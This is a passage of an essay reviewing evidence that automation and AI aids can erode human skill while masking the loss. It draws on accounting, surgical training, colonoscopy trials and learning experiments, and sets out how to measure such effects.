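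The estimated rate also varies greatly with the task chosen. By the same method, counting the one pilot who had trouble reaching the beacon would give a rate of about 0.0003 a month, while counting the 15 who made at least one navigation error would give about 0.012. Park and colleagues also cite Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that pilots kept their motor skills, although that study's title says the opposite.

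The same paper fits the equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as the measure of delegation. With 102 data points, this test is more demanding than the other four. But students with internet access may still do all the calculations themselves, and many other things changed in those schools over two decades. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis cannot establish cause.

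One set of simulations predicts that human capability will collapse once AI reaches about 85% of expert human performance. The researchers describe this threshold as a hypothesis that follows from their equations and that long-term studies have yet to test. In the simulations, doing 20% of tasks without AI left people with 92% more capability than the baseline. Occasional practice probably helps, as the meta-analyses suggest, but the 92% figure depends on the same untested equations.

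It is harder to accept their claim that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of AI-free practice to recover. In their equation, how fast people learn depends only on their current capability, so a former expert who has lost a skill relearns it as slowly as a beginner learns it. This conflicts with evidence that people usually relearn skills faster than they first learned them.

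### How assistance could help at first and harm later

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) examines whether AI that makes every worker more productive today could lower productivity in the long run. In its model, workers choose how much effort to put in, and effort helps them reach higher skill levels. Better AI assistance lets them put in less, so over time fewer of them may reach or stay at those levels.

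An invented example shows how this could happen. Skilled workers complete 10 tasks a day without AI and 11 with it, while unskilled workers complete 4 without it and 6 with it. At first, 80% of the workers are skilled. After several years with AI, only 40% are.

| | Share of skilled workers | Average tasks per day |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80% | 8.8 |
| Soon after AI arrives | 80% | 10.0 |
| Several years later | 40% | 8.0 |

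The AI still helps every worker in the final row, but fewer of them are skilled. An employer who measured productivity only in the first months would see a clear gain and miss the later fall. The size of that fall depends on how many workers lose skill. If 60% remained skilled, the average would be 9.0, still slightly better than before AI.

Aouad and colleagues identify the conditions for such a fall and show that it can be arbitrarily large in their model. Their result applies to the steady state, in which the mix of skill levels has stopped changing. To predict whether and when a real workplace would reach that state, researchers would need to measure how much AI reduces its workers' effort and how quickly their skills change as a result.

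## Why good results with the aid can hide the loss

If workers lose skill while an aid keeps their results high, those results hide the loss. A simple calculation shows how far skill can fall while results stay high.

Suppose an aid gets a share *a* of cases right, and the people who use it catch a share *c* of its errors. If they never overrule a correct result, their combined accuracy is:

Accuracy with the aid = a + (1 − a) × c

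The table uses invented numbers to show how the two kinds of performance could separate over five years.

| Year | Aid's own accuracy | Share of its errors that staff catch | Accuracy with the aid | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 80% | 99.6% | 90% |
| 3 | 98% | 40% | 98.8% | 70% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 20% | 99.6% | 60% |

By the third year, the staff have become 20 points less accurate on their own, but accuracy with the aid has dropped by only 0.8 points. The vendor then improves the aid, and by the fifth year the combined result is back where it started. The decline would be easier to notice in a count of errors than in the accuracy figure, because errors triple from 4 to 12 per 1,000 cases between the first and third years. But someone has to find the errors to count them, and the staff are catching fewer of them.

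Good results can also hide a machine's weaknesses, as they did with the drug pumps in heart surgery. *Operating in the shadows* (Beane, 2017), a doctoral thesis on robotic surgery, compared operations done with well-maintained robots to operations done with an unreliable one. Patients did just as well with the unreliable robot because the surgical teams made up for its faults with extra work, much of which went unnoticed.

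### Why people may not notice their own decline

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, argue that people who do a task with an AI aid, unlike people who stop doing it, may not know that they are out of practice. A radiologist with such an aid still reads scans every day and gets good results, and so has no reminder that the aid now does some of the mental work, such as telling similar abnormalities apart.

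Learners may also mistakenly think they understand a task because they can complete it with the aid, or assume that the aid has shown them every possibility. Their scores may rise quickly during training, even if they are learning less than people who train without the aid.

Macnamara and colleagues also distinguish skill loss from complacency and automation bias. Those two problems involve relying too much on the aid, so they end when it is removed, but lost skill does not immediately return.

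Macnamara and colleagues argue from related evidence and did not test whether people notice their own decline. At the time, they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. They cite the Boeing 747 simulator study as showing major declines in pilots' cognitive skills, but that study tested the pilots only once, so it could not measure decline. Also, if an aid is sometimes unavailable, its users would occasionally see how well they manage alone.

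*Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) surveyed 403 professional writers and asked what they did to maintain their skills, partly because writers might not know how much their skills had declined. Writers who regarded AI as a collaborator reported higher productivity and satisfaction, while those who regarded it as a rival reported doing more to maintain their skills. Writers who strongly held both views reported both high productivity and high skill maintenance. The survey was conducted only once and did not test anyone's writing, so it cannot show that skills had changed. But it suggests that an employer could find staff productive and satisfied even though they do little to maintain their skills.

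### Faults that a controller corrects

The "camouflage" Bainbridge described, in which a controller hides a developing fault by making up for it, can last for months. Suppose scale builds up in a plant's cooling pipes. To keep the temperature on target, the controller has to open a valve, which starts at 50% open, by another 5 percentage points each month. The temperature chart stays flat for ten months, until the valve is fully open, and then the temperature climbs.

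A technician who worked the valve by hand would probably have noticed that they had to open it further every month. Bainbridge wrote that manual operators notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they use for control, though they may miss changes in others. With the automatic controller, the technician learns of the problem only when there is no reserve cooling left.

Bainbridge therefore recommended that controllers also watch for unusual changes in the variables, and that automatic systems fail obviously instead of gradually getting worse. In the invented plant, an alarm set at 70% open would have sounded after four months, leaving six months to clean the pipes.

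### An accounting firm that removed its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm that discovered its loss of skill only after it removed the automation. The firm has nearly 1,000 employees and does accounting for other companies. The researchers found the problem by accident while asking its staff about automation in general.

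The software handled fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars. A company spreads the cost of these assets over several years, which is called depreciation. In Finland, where the firm is based, a company can deduct different amounts in its accounts and its tax return. Suppose it buys a machine for €100,000 and deducts €10,000 a year in its accounts, but 25% of the remaining value each year in its tax return. The tax deductions are €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second, so after two years they exceed the deductions in the accounts by €23,750. An accountant has to track such differences for every asset, and they become hard to trace if nobody does so for several years.

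Accountants entered an asset's price and the depreciation method, and the software calculated the depreciation and produced reports for the accounts, the auditors and the tax office, on a form that looked like the official one. The vendor updated the software whenever the law changed. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, and one accountant recalled copying them into her replies.

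*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the same firm, gives the software's period of use as over a decade, from 2005 to 2015. The 2023 paper gives seven years, from 2008 to 2015. The 2023 paper's figure is probably more reliable, because the researchers had by then interviewed several of the staff again and could check the sequence of events with them.

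In 2015 the firm's managers replaced the software to bring all the accounting into one system. The new system had no functions specifically for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do most of that work in spreadsheets. They could request features before the switch, but they did not know everything the old software did. One accountant said the function for recording depreciation differences was left out because people thought it was a "luxury feature".

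Some months after the change, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets did not match. The accountants had not recorded the depreciation differences because they had not realised they needed to. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The firm had to call in consultants from the old software's vendor, who traced the differences and produced correct tax reports.

The accountants had seen no sign of trouble because the software made almost no mistakes. Before it arrived, they had often learned of errors or unclear items in their reports when the tax office contacted them. With the software, these queries almost stopped. The accountants rarely opened its explanations of its calculations, and they stopped checking its reports before submitting them, although they were legally responsible for the reports. One accountant told the researchers that there had been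 no danger, because the software worked.

The managers had known the firm needed to keep its expertise, so they appointed one accountant to attend outside training and teach the others. But they only encouraged the rest to attend, and never tested their skills. The software was saving time and causing no visible problems, so they saw no reason to insist. The appointed accountant disliked the decision to remove the software and left soon afterwards, taking much of the remaining expertise.

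The accountants recovered their skills by studying the law, the old software's manual and its past calculations, and by writing their own manuals. The firm held workshops and made outside training compulsory, and by mid-2017 skills were clearly improving. The loss was not permanent, but recovery took many months, during which the firm still had clients to serve.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe the loss of skill as the result of feedback loops. In their model, relying on the software made people complacent, so they engaged less with the work and lost skill. The work then became harder, which made the software more attractive. Good results also made managers less likely to enforce training. Practising accountants who reviewed the model found it relevant to their work, but this does not establish that the loops caused the loss.

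The evidence comes from interviews at one firm and relies on people's memories. Only four of those interviewed had experienced the loss themselves, and nobody had tested their skills before, during or after the years with the software. A poor handover may explain part of the trouble, since even a skilled accountant can miss a step that the old system did and the new one doesn't. At least one of the accountants had never done the work manually, so she had no manual skill to lose.

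The software may still have been worthwhile. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard. The researchers did not calculate whether the hours it saved outweighed the errors and retraining.

### Losing the means to work without the aid

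An organisation can lose its ability to manage without an aid even if some of its staff still have the skills. It also needs up-to-date procedures, enough people to do the work and someone who can train others. Suppose a department needs 12 people to process its cases by hand but only four with an aid. If it cuts its staff to four, they cannot keep up when the aid fails, even if all four can still do the work by hand.

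A department that cancels a yearly exercise in manual work saves time immediately, and its results with the aid do not change, so the cut may look sensible. The loss of skill appears only when the aid is unavailable, and by then the managers who cancelled the exercise may have changed jobs.

Some of the accounting firm's knowledge had moved to the vendor. The vendor followed changes in tax law and built them into the software, so the accountants had less reason to learn them. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that such dependence gives a vendor more bargaining power. The firm was fortunate that the vendor still existed and could send consultants.

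Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. That spending is hard to justify in a budget, since the system's record of success makes the training seem unnecessary.

### When newcomers never learn the manual work

Suppose all 20 people in a department learned the work manually before it adopted an aid. Each year, two of them retire and the department replaces them with two people who have only worked with the aid. After five years, half of the staff can work without it, and after ten years nobody can.

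Early results with the aid can be a poor guide to later ones. If experienced staff catch its errors because they know what a correct result looks like, a trial in the first year partly measures their past training. The aid could become less safe once newcomers replace them, even if its accuracy never changes.

Matt Beane, who studies how people learn to work with new technology, found a similar problem in surgical training. According to his article *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), he observed 94 operations totaling 478 hours at five hospitals and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more.

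In traditional open surgery, a trainee and a senior surgeon work side by side, often both with their hands in the patient. The senior surgeon needs the help, and the trainee takes on harder parts over time. In robotic surgery, the senior surgeon controls all the robot's arms from a console and so can do nearly everything alone. Beane (2020) writes in *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* that a trainee may be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes in a four-hour operation. The senior surgeon knows that the trainee needs practice but would be slower and make more mistakes. Beane told UC Santa Barbara, his university, that trainees got "ten to twenty times less practice".

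*Shadow Learning* (2018), Beane's journal paper on the research, reports that only a minority of the trainees became competent in robotic surgery. Those who did had specialised early at the expense of their general training, rehearsed in ways the profession did not favour, and operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Some trainees sought out departments where the senior surgeons knew less about the robot. These surgeons were more willing to let trainees operate, partly because they were less able to spot poor work.

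People may also break rules to keep a skill they already have. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual control.

While a senior surgeon does most of the operating, patients can do well even if the trainee learns little. Weak training would show in patients' results only later, when the trainees operated without that surgeon. Beane reports that the supply of experts was falling relative to demand, but the study did not track patients' results after trainees entered independent practice.

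Beane's research shows that a new machine can deprive beginners of the work they learn from, even if an expert still does that work. It does not show what happens when a machine takes over a surgeon's judgement, because the robots he studied did not operate by themselves. The trainees were also struggling to learn the new method, rather than to keep an old one as a fallback. Beane notes that they had to learn both open and robotic surgery without enough time for either, and often mastered neither.

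Callen Anthony of New York University studied a case closer to automation at an investment bank. According to Beane, junior analysts collected reports from software that helped value companies, and senior partners interpreted them. This saved the partners time but kept the juniors away from the work they needed to learn. In one group, juniors and partners did the analysis together. They worked more slowly and made some mistakes that were hard to catch, but they also discovered that different software packages' valuations of the same company sometimes differed by billions of dollars, which they might never have learned under the usual division of work.

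Robotic training has probably changed since Beane's fieldwork, completed by 2017. *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* (2018) likewise found that the distance between trainer and trainee weakened apprenticeship and called for new teaching methods. The medical campus CU Anschutz has since described a class in which trainees practise at the console. But in *Structured Resident Training in Robotic Surgery*, Porterfield, Podolsky and colleagues (2026) wrote that surgeons had still not agreed on a universal training pathway.

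### How many cases a trial would need

The rarer an aid's failures are, the larger a trial has to be to include one. Suppose an aid fails once in 10,000 cases and evaluators try it on 500. The chance that the trial contains at least one failure is:

1 − 0.9999^500 ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

If the aid fails in 0.01% of cases, it would take about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A trial of 500 cases without a failure would also be weak evidence of the aid's reliability, because it is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%, 60 times the true rate.

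A single failure would show only whether one person noticed it. Suppose users miss 20% of failures, and the evaluators want to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of failures they need is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the miss rate (0.20) and d is the margin of error (0.10). The answer is about 62 failures, which would take about 620,000 cases to collect. A physician who handles 20 cases a day, 250 days a year, would need 124 years.

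Showing that users get worse over time would take even longer. Suppose new users miss 20% of failures and experienced users miss 40%. Evaluators would need about 82 failures in each group, or more than 1.6 million cases in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A hospital's rate of missed failures could therefore double before the hospital had enough data to notice.

These calculations assume that cases are independent, that the failure rate stays constant, and that evaluators find out about every failure, including those that users miss. But a software update might cause a burst of failures. If failures came in bursts of ten at the same average rate, a burst would begin once in 100,000 cases, and the chance of one beginning during the 500-case trial would fall to about 0.5%. Failures may also be concentrated in unusual cases, which a trial on routine cases would leave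 out.

Evaluators can shorten the wait for failures by planting some, as a later section explains. But the accounting firm would have had no warning even from an accurate failure rate, because its software was still working when the managers removed it.

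## What tests without the aid have found

The accounting firm discovered its loss of skill by accident. In a withdrawal test, researchers deliberately remove the aid to see how well people work without it. They can choose when to test and give everyone the same task, but a low score can still have several explanations. Researchers can rule out some of these, depending on what they compare the score with.

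### What each comparison can show

Comparing people's work with and without the aid shows how much it helps them, but not whether they have lost any skill. A radiologist who finds 90% of tumours with an aid and 80% without it may also have found 80% before she ever used it.

Testing people before they start using the aid gives researchers a baseline, which the simulator test of Boeing 747 pilots lacked. But scores can change for reasons other than the aid. More practice may raise the later score and hide a loss of skill, and a heavier workload may lower it even if no skill has been lost.

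Researchers can deal with this by deciding at random who gets the aid and who works without it. Any other change should then affect both groups about equally, so subtraction gives the effect of the aid on unaided performance:

Effect = (change in the aided group) − (change in the never-aided group)

Suppose trainees who practice with an aid improve from 50 to 60 on an unaided test, while those who practice without it improve from 50 to 75. The aid's effect is 10 − 25, or −15 points, because the trainees who used it learned less, even though both groups improved.

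The timing of the test also matters, because people who have just lost an aid may try less hard for a while. The table uses invented scores to show how three different problems would look. Scores for a group that never had the aid are in parentheses.

| Problem | Before the aid | Just after losing it | A week later, without practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of an old skill | 80 (80) | 70 (80) | 70 (80) |
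| Weaker learning of a new skill | 50 (50) | 60 (75) | 60 (75) |
| Brief drop in effort | 80 (80) | 70 (80) | 80 (80) |

Just after people lose the aid, a brief drop in effort looks exactly like a lost skill. Only the later test separates them.

None of these comparisons shows whether the harm grows with longer use. To find that out, researchers need to compare people who have used the aid for different lengths of time.

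### Returning to manual work after two hours

Early laboratory studies tested whether the amount of work an aid takes over affects how well people manage without it. Manzey and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Endsley and Kiris as evidence that intermediate automation, which leaves people part of the task, helps them keep their skill and awareness of the situation.

By contrast, a 2002 study by Lorenz and colleagues found that people who had used a more automated aid coped better when the automation failed completely. The study used an earlier version of AutoCAMS, the space-capsule simulation, and compared an aid that recommended repairs with one that also carried them out unless the operator objected. People who used the second aid had also spent more time checking its diagnoses. But the two groups worked under different time pressure, and everyone improved a lot with practice, so Manzey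 and colleagues considered the result hard to interpret.

The first AutoCAMS experiment by Manzey and colleagues included a withdrawal test. The students first worked without an aid for 40 minutes. Three of the four groups then had an aid for two hours, after which everyone worked without one for another 40 minutes. The faults in each period matched in type and difficulty.

Students diagnosed 81% to 86% of the faults correctly before they had an aid, and nearly 100% with it. After the aid was removed, they were about as accurate as they had been at the start, and they reached the right diagnosis faster. The researchers attributed the greater speed to practice.

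The researchers measured how well students controlled the capsule during a fault by how long the oxygen level stayed outside its target range. Students whose aid had only named the fault or recommended a repair did considerably better than at the start. Those whose aid had carried out the repair did slightly worse, and their ratings of their own workload rose the most when they lost the aid.

Missed practice could explain this pattern. The most automated aid had controlled the capsule for one group of students through 18 faults, while the other students had controlled it themselves. All three aids had named the fault, but students in every group had kept checking the readings, so they may have continued to practise diagnosis.

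Manzey and colleagues called this evidence weak. The difference became statistically significant when they combined the two less automated groups and compared them with the third. The students had also learned the simulation only the day before. The third group barely changed while the others improved, so it had mostly missed a chance to learn and had lost little of its earlier skill.

Two features of the experiment could have hidden a larger effect. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis just before the students lost access to it, which may have made them more careful. The researchers also compared the aided students with their own earlier scores, not with the group that had worked manually throughout, so the analysis does not show how much more the aided students might have improved without an aid.

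### Colonoscopy in Poland

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites only one study with direct evidence that AI had reduced clinicians' unaided skill. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined the work of 19 endoscopists, physicians who inspect the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. They look for and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

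In late 2021, four Polish centres taking part in a trial called ACCEPT introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The software was switched on or off at random according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those done on days without the software in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

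Before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648 patients), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Most of the endoscopists had a lower rate in the second period, so a few doctors do not account for the whole decline.

The patients had also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and the share of men, who are more likely to have adenomas, rose from 38.0% to 45.4%. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the second period. Without this adjustment, the odds were about 27% lower, so the changes in age and sex do not explain the fall.

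Other changes might explain the drop in detection. The doctors did 795 eligible colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including 734 with AI. That is an increase of 74%, even without the first 100 at each centre. Doctors with more patients may have less time to inspect each one, and Budzyń and colleagues do not list inspection time among the data they collected. A centre that takes many more patients may also take people who are less likely to have adenomas. The researchers could not check this fully because the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of the patients. *Augmentation or erosion* also mentions seasonal variation and trends over time as possible explanations.

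The random dates allow a fair comparison between days with and without AI, but they do not solve this problem, because all the doctors had already started using AI. To run a randomised test of deskilling, researchers would have had to assign AI at random to some doctors or centres and not to others, and then compare their unaided work.

Fortune (2025) added to the confusion by describing the doctors as doing worse after having the tools "taken away", although they still had AI on other days. The article also reports Romańczyk's speculation that over-reliance was part of the cause.

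If AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors averaged about 34 unaided colonoscopies each in the second period, compared with 42 in the first, and including the omitted procedures would narrow that gap. Physicians with decades of experience are unlikely to lose a fifth of their detection rate after such a small reduction. A change of habit seems more plausible. Someone used to the software marking suspicious areas may search less actively when it is off. Such a habit could form quickly and might also disappear quickly. The 21% relative decline is therefore a poor basis for estimating how fast physicians forget a skill, though Park and colleagues used it that way in their model.

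It is also uncertain how much the decline mattered to patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods, at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy. But advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could have missed a rise or fall of almost half.

### Colonoscopy in Norway

A later trial found no such decline. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This share tends to rise and fall with adenoma detection.

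| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI significantly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gain to last after they removed the AI, but once they adjusted for differences in patients and doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before AI. This suggests neither lasting learning nor loss. The unadjusted detection rate of 36.3% in the last phase seems to support a lasting gain, but the patients in that phase were older, and the doctors contributed unequally to it. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies, while one with a high detection rate did 132.

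For the experienced doctors, who resemble the Polish ones more closely, the odds were 7% lower after AI than before it (95% confidence interval, 24% lower to 12% higher). This interval excludes a decline as large as the Polish estimate of 31%, but not a smaller one. The Polish estimate is also uncertain, with an interval from 11% to 47%, so both results could be consistent with a moderate loss.

The Norwegian doctors had used AI more. The experienced ones averaged 181 colonoscopies with it, while the Polish doctors did about 39 each in the period analysed. If detection declined steadily with use, it should have fallen more among the Norwegian doctors. However, the software had not improved their detection while it was on, so they may never have come to depend on it.

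The trials also differ in when they measured unaided work. In Poland, days with and without AI alternated. In Norway, the experienced doctors did an average of 174 colonoscopies after the researchers removed AI, and averaging over that many could have hidden a brief loss. If their detection rate had fallen by 6 percentage points for the first 30 procedures and then recovered completely, the average for the whole phase would have fallen by only about 1 point, roughly what Pedersen and colleagues observed.

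This trial was not randomised either. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, with no comparison group that never used AI. Experience that younger doctors gained over the two years might have masked a loss of skill, although Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time since a doctor's first colonoscopy in the study. Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, so the different results do not reflect a dispute between rival groups.

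An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, interprets a study by Okumura and colleagues as a sign that doctors can keep learning while they use AI software. The colonoscopy studies give a reason to test for deskilling, but they do not establish that AI causes it.

### When people learn less because they had help

A student who lets AI solve practice problems may never learn the skill that a later test requires. This failure to learn is easier to detect than forgetting in experts, because beginners normally improve within a few sessions and researchers can test whether they do.

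*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in high-school mathematics. Students who had help from GPT-4, an AI model, during practice later did worse without it. A version that guided students through the problems did less harm. Liu and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025), in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework did worse on a later test of what they remembered.

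Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that when people were learning to program, AI help could weaken their understanding of concepts and their ability to read code and find errors in it. But some ways of using AI, in which people kept thinking about the problem, preserved learning. Liu and colleagues note that the study was small.

A puzzle experiment shows why a comparison group matters. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked 124 adults to put six objects in order using five clues. They first worked alone for about eight minutes. For the next 20 minutes, two groups could ask a simulated AI to reveal the correct position of one object at a time, while a third group had no help. Each request cost 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other, and points were worth money. Finally, everyone worked alone again.

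All three groups improved between the first and last phases, so a simple before-and-after test would have shown no harm. But the groups improved by different amounts.

| Group | Gain in correctly placed objects per minute | Average time per puzzle in the last phase |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
| Expensive AI help | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
| Cheap AI help | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

The group with cheap AI help gained 0.63 fewer objects per minute than the group with no AI. The evidence is weak, because the difference was significant only in a one-sided test at the 10% level, which is a lenient standard. In the last phase, the groups were about equally accurate, but the group with cheap help was slower. The group with expensive help was at least as fast as the group with no AI, so merely having help available did not slow people down.

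Wu and colleagues also found that participants who spent more of their time working on a puzzle before asking for help improved more. The number of requests made no difference once the researchers allowed for initial ability. This fits the idea that the practice people miss matters more than how often they use an aid. But participants chose how long to work alone, and those who persisted may have been more motivated from the start.

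The experiment also measured masking. When the researchers predicted people's final scores from their scores in the middle phase, they overestimated the unaided performance of those who had used AI by 0.22 objects per minute, about 6% of the 3.42 that group actually achieved. They underestimated the performance of those who had not used AI.

Help during training does not always weaken learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, concluded that trainees who started with AI went on to perform better colonoscopies than conventionally trained ones. The study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists, so differences between individuals could easily have influenced the result. But software that marks a growth also shows a beginner what one looks like, while a chatbot that supplies an answer may leave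 the student with nothing to practise.

### A drop within minutes

Liu and colleagues found that people could do worse without AI after a single short session using it. In three randomised experiments, 1,222 adults recruited online solved fraction problems or answered reading questions. One group could ask GPT-5, which had been given the fraction problems and their solutions, so participants could get a solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI, without warning in the first experiment, and gave both groups the same three final problems. Each session took about 13 to 15 minutes in total.

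Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they skipped or got wrong. The researchers treated skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying. The table gives the results for the final three problems.

| Experiment | Solved after AI | Solved without earlier AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped without earlier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fractions experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
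| Second fractions experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group who could not do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. The researchers excluded 26% of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group, so more people who were weak at fractions remained in the AI group.

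They corrected this in the second experiment by testing everyone on easy fractions before the AI was available. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of solutions it had already seen, then removed it before the final problems, so that the screen changed in a similar way for both groups. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6 but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In the reading experiment, both differences were significant.

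Skipping cannot explain the whole gap between the AI group and the comparison group. In each experiment, the AI group's extra skipped problems make up only about half of the difference in problems solved. Even if the AI group would have solved all of those extra problems, it would still have given more wrong answers than the comparison group. Some people may have tried less hard without skipping.

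The adults probably did not forget how to multiply fractions in ten minutes. The comparison group had just worked through 11 or 12 problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, so it was better prepared for the last three. People who had received instant answers may also have found working without them slow. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, and that people who rarely work through difficulties do not learn what they can manage alone. The experiments did not test either explanation.

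Final scores seemed to depend on how people used the AI. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the comparison group, and those who said they had not used the AI solved 89%. These groups had scored similarly on the first test, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the results do not prove that hints are safer.

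Money may also affect the result. In the puzzle experiment, participants earned more for each correct solution, and those who had used cheap AI help ended up slower but no less accurate. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, people lost nothing by giving up. The tasks and the type of help also differed, so the effect of money would need its own test. At work, mistakes usually have consequences, so people may try harder when they lose their aid.

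### Four weeks of checking the news

Researchers have to test people again after a break to tell a brief drop from a lasting one. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that did this with 67 people, who judged whether news headlines and their pictures were real or fake. They attended sessions at the start of the study, after two weeks and after four weeks. In each session, they judged some items alone, discussed them with an AI system, and then judged new items alone.

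People were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the AI's help. But when they judged new items without it straight afterwards, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of this decline came from failing to recognise fake items.

The drop was smaller in the tests at the beginning of each session. Accuracy in these tests was 6.8 points lower after four weeks, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the change could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues thought people had partly recovered between sessions, and that short-term dependence on the AI or tiredness had caused at least some of the larger drop. The pattern looks more like a temporary effect that grew from session to session than a steady loss of skill.

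Every participant used the AI, so the study cannot show that it caused either decline. People might have become bored and done worse by the third session even without it. They also judged only a few items at a time from a set of 49, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the change. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded ten more for failing attention checks, so those who remained may not be typical.

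The participants were poor judges of what they had learned. Rani and colleagues classified 18 of the 67 as people who had doubted the AI at first but came to believe it was teaching them to recognise false information. Over the same four weeks, the group as a whole did not improve when tested without the AI.

### What fast effects mean for longer use

These experiments show that some costs of an aid do not take months to develop. In the fractions experiments, the cost was present within 15 minutes, but it was hidden during practice because people solved more problems with AI. The researchers saw the cost when they took the AI away.

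These studies do not show that longer use makes the problem worse, because none of them randomly assigned people to different lengths of use before testing them without the aid. Manzey and colleagues varied the length of use in their second AutoCAMS experiment, but they measured whether students caught a wrong diagnosis while they still had the aid. Rani and colleagues tested the same people repeatedly over a month, so their results cannot separate the effect of more AI use from the effect of repeating the task.

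Comparing studies doesn't answer the question either. People did worse after minutes of help with fractions, while the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after months with AI. This doesn't mean that long use is safer, because the doctors were trained professionals doing their normal work, and their software marked things on a screen instead of solving the problem for them.

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI and did not test them again, so the drop might have lasted for minutes or for days. They leave open whether daily use would make the drop larger or smaller. People who regularly switch between working with and without AI might get better at switching, or they might increasingly avoid unaided work and lose the practice that maintains a skill.

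A fast effect also makes it harder to interpret a test after long use. Suppose staff score 80 on an unaided test before they get an aid, 72 if they lose the aid after one day, and 68 if they lose it after two years. At most four of the 12 points lost after two years could be due to the longer use, because eight were already gone after a day. Someone who knew only the first and last scores might blame the two years of use for all 12.

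## How to detect and limit late effects

To detect late effects, evaluators have to measure people's work with and without the aid, repeatedly over a long period. Suppose a group of hospitals is about to introduce software that marks possible tumours on chest scans. The radiologists will still read every scan, but with the marks on the screen. The table outlines an evaluation the hospitals could run.

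| Part of the plan | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| A test without the aid before it arrives | The starting point for measuring any loss |
| A comparison group that gets the aid two years later | Changes that the aid did not cause |
| Repeated tests without the aid | Skill loss, and whether it grows with use |
| Planted failures | Reduced checking and commission errors |
| Sessions at peak workload | Complacency that needs competing tasks, and clumsy automation |
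| Separate follow-up of new staff | Skills that newcomers never learn |

### The baseline and the comparison group

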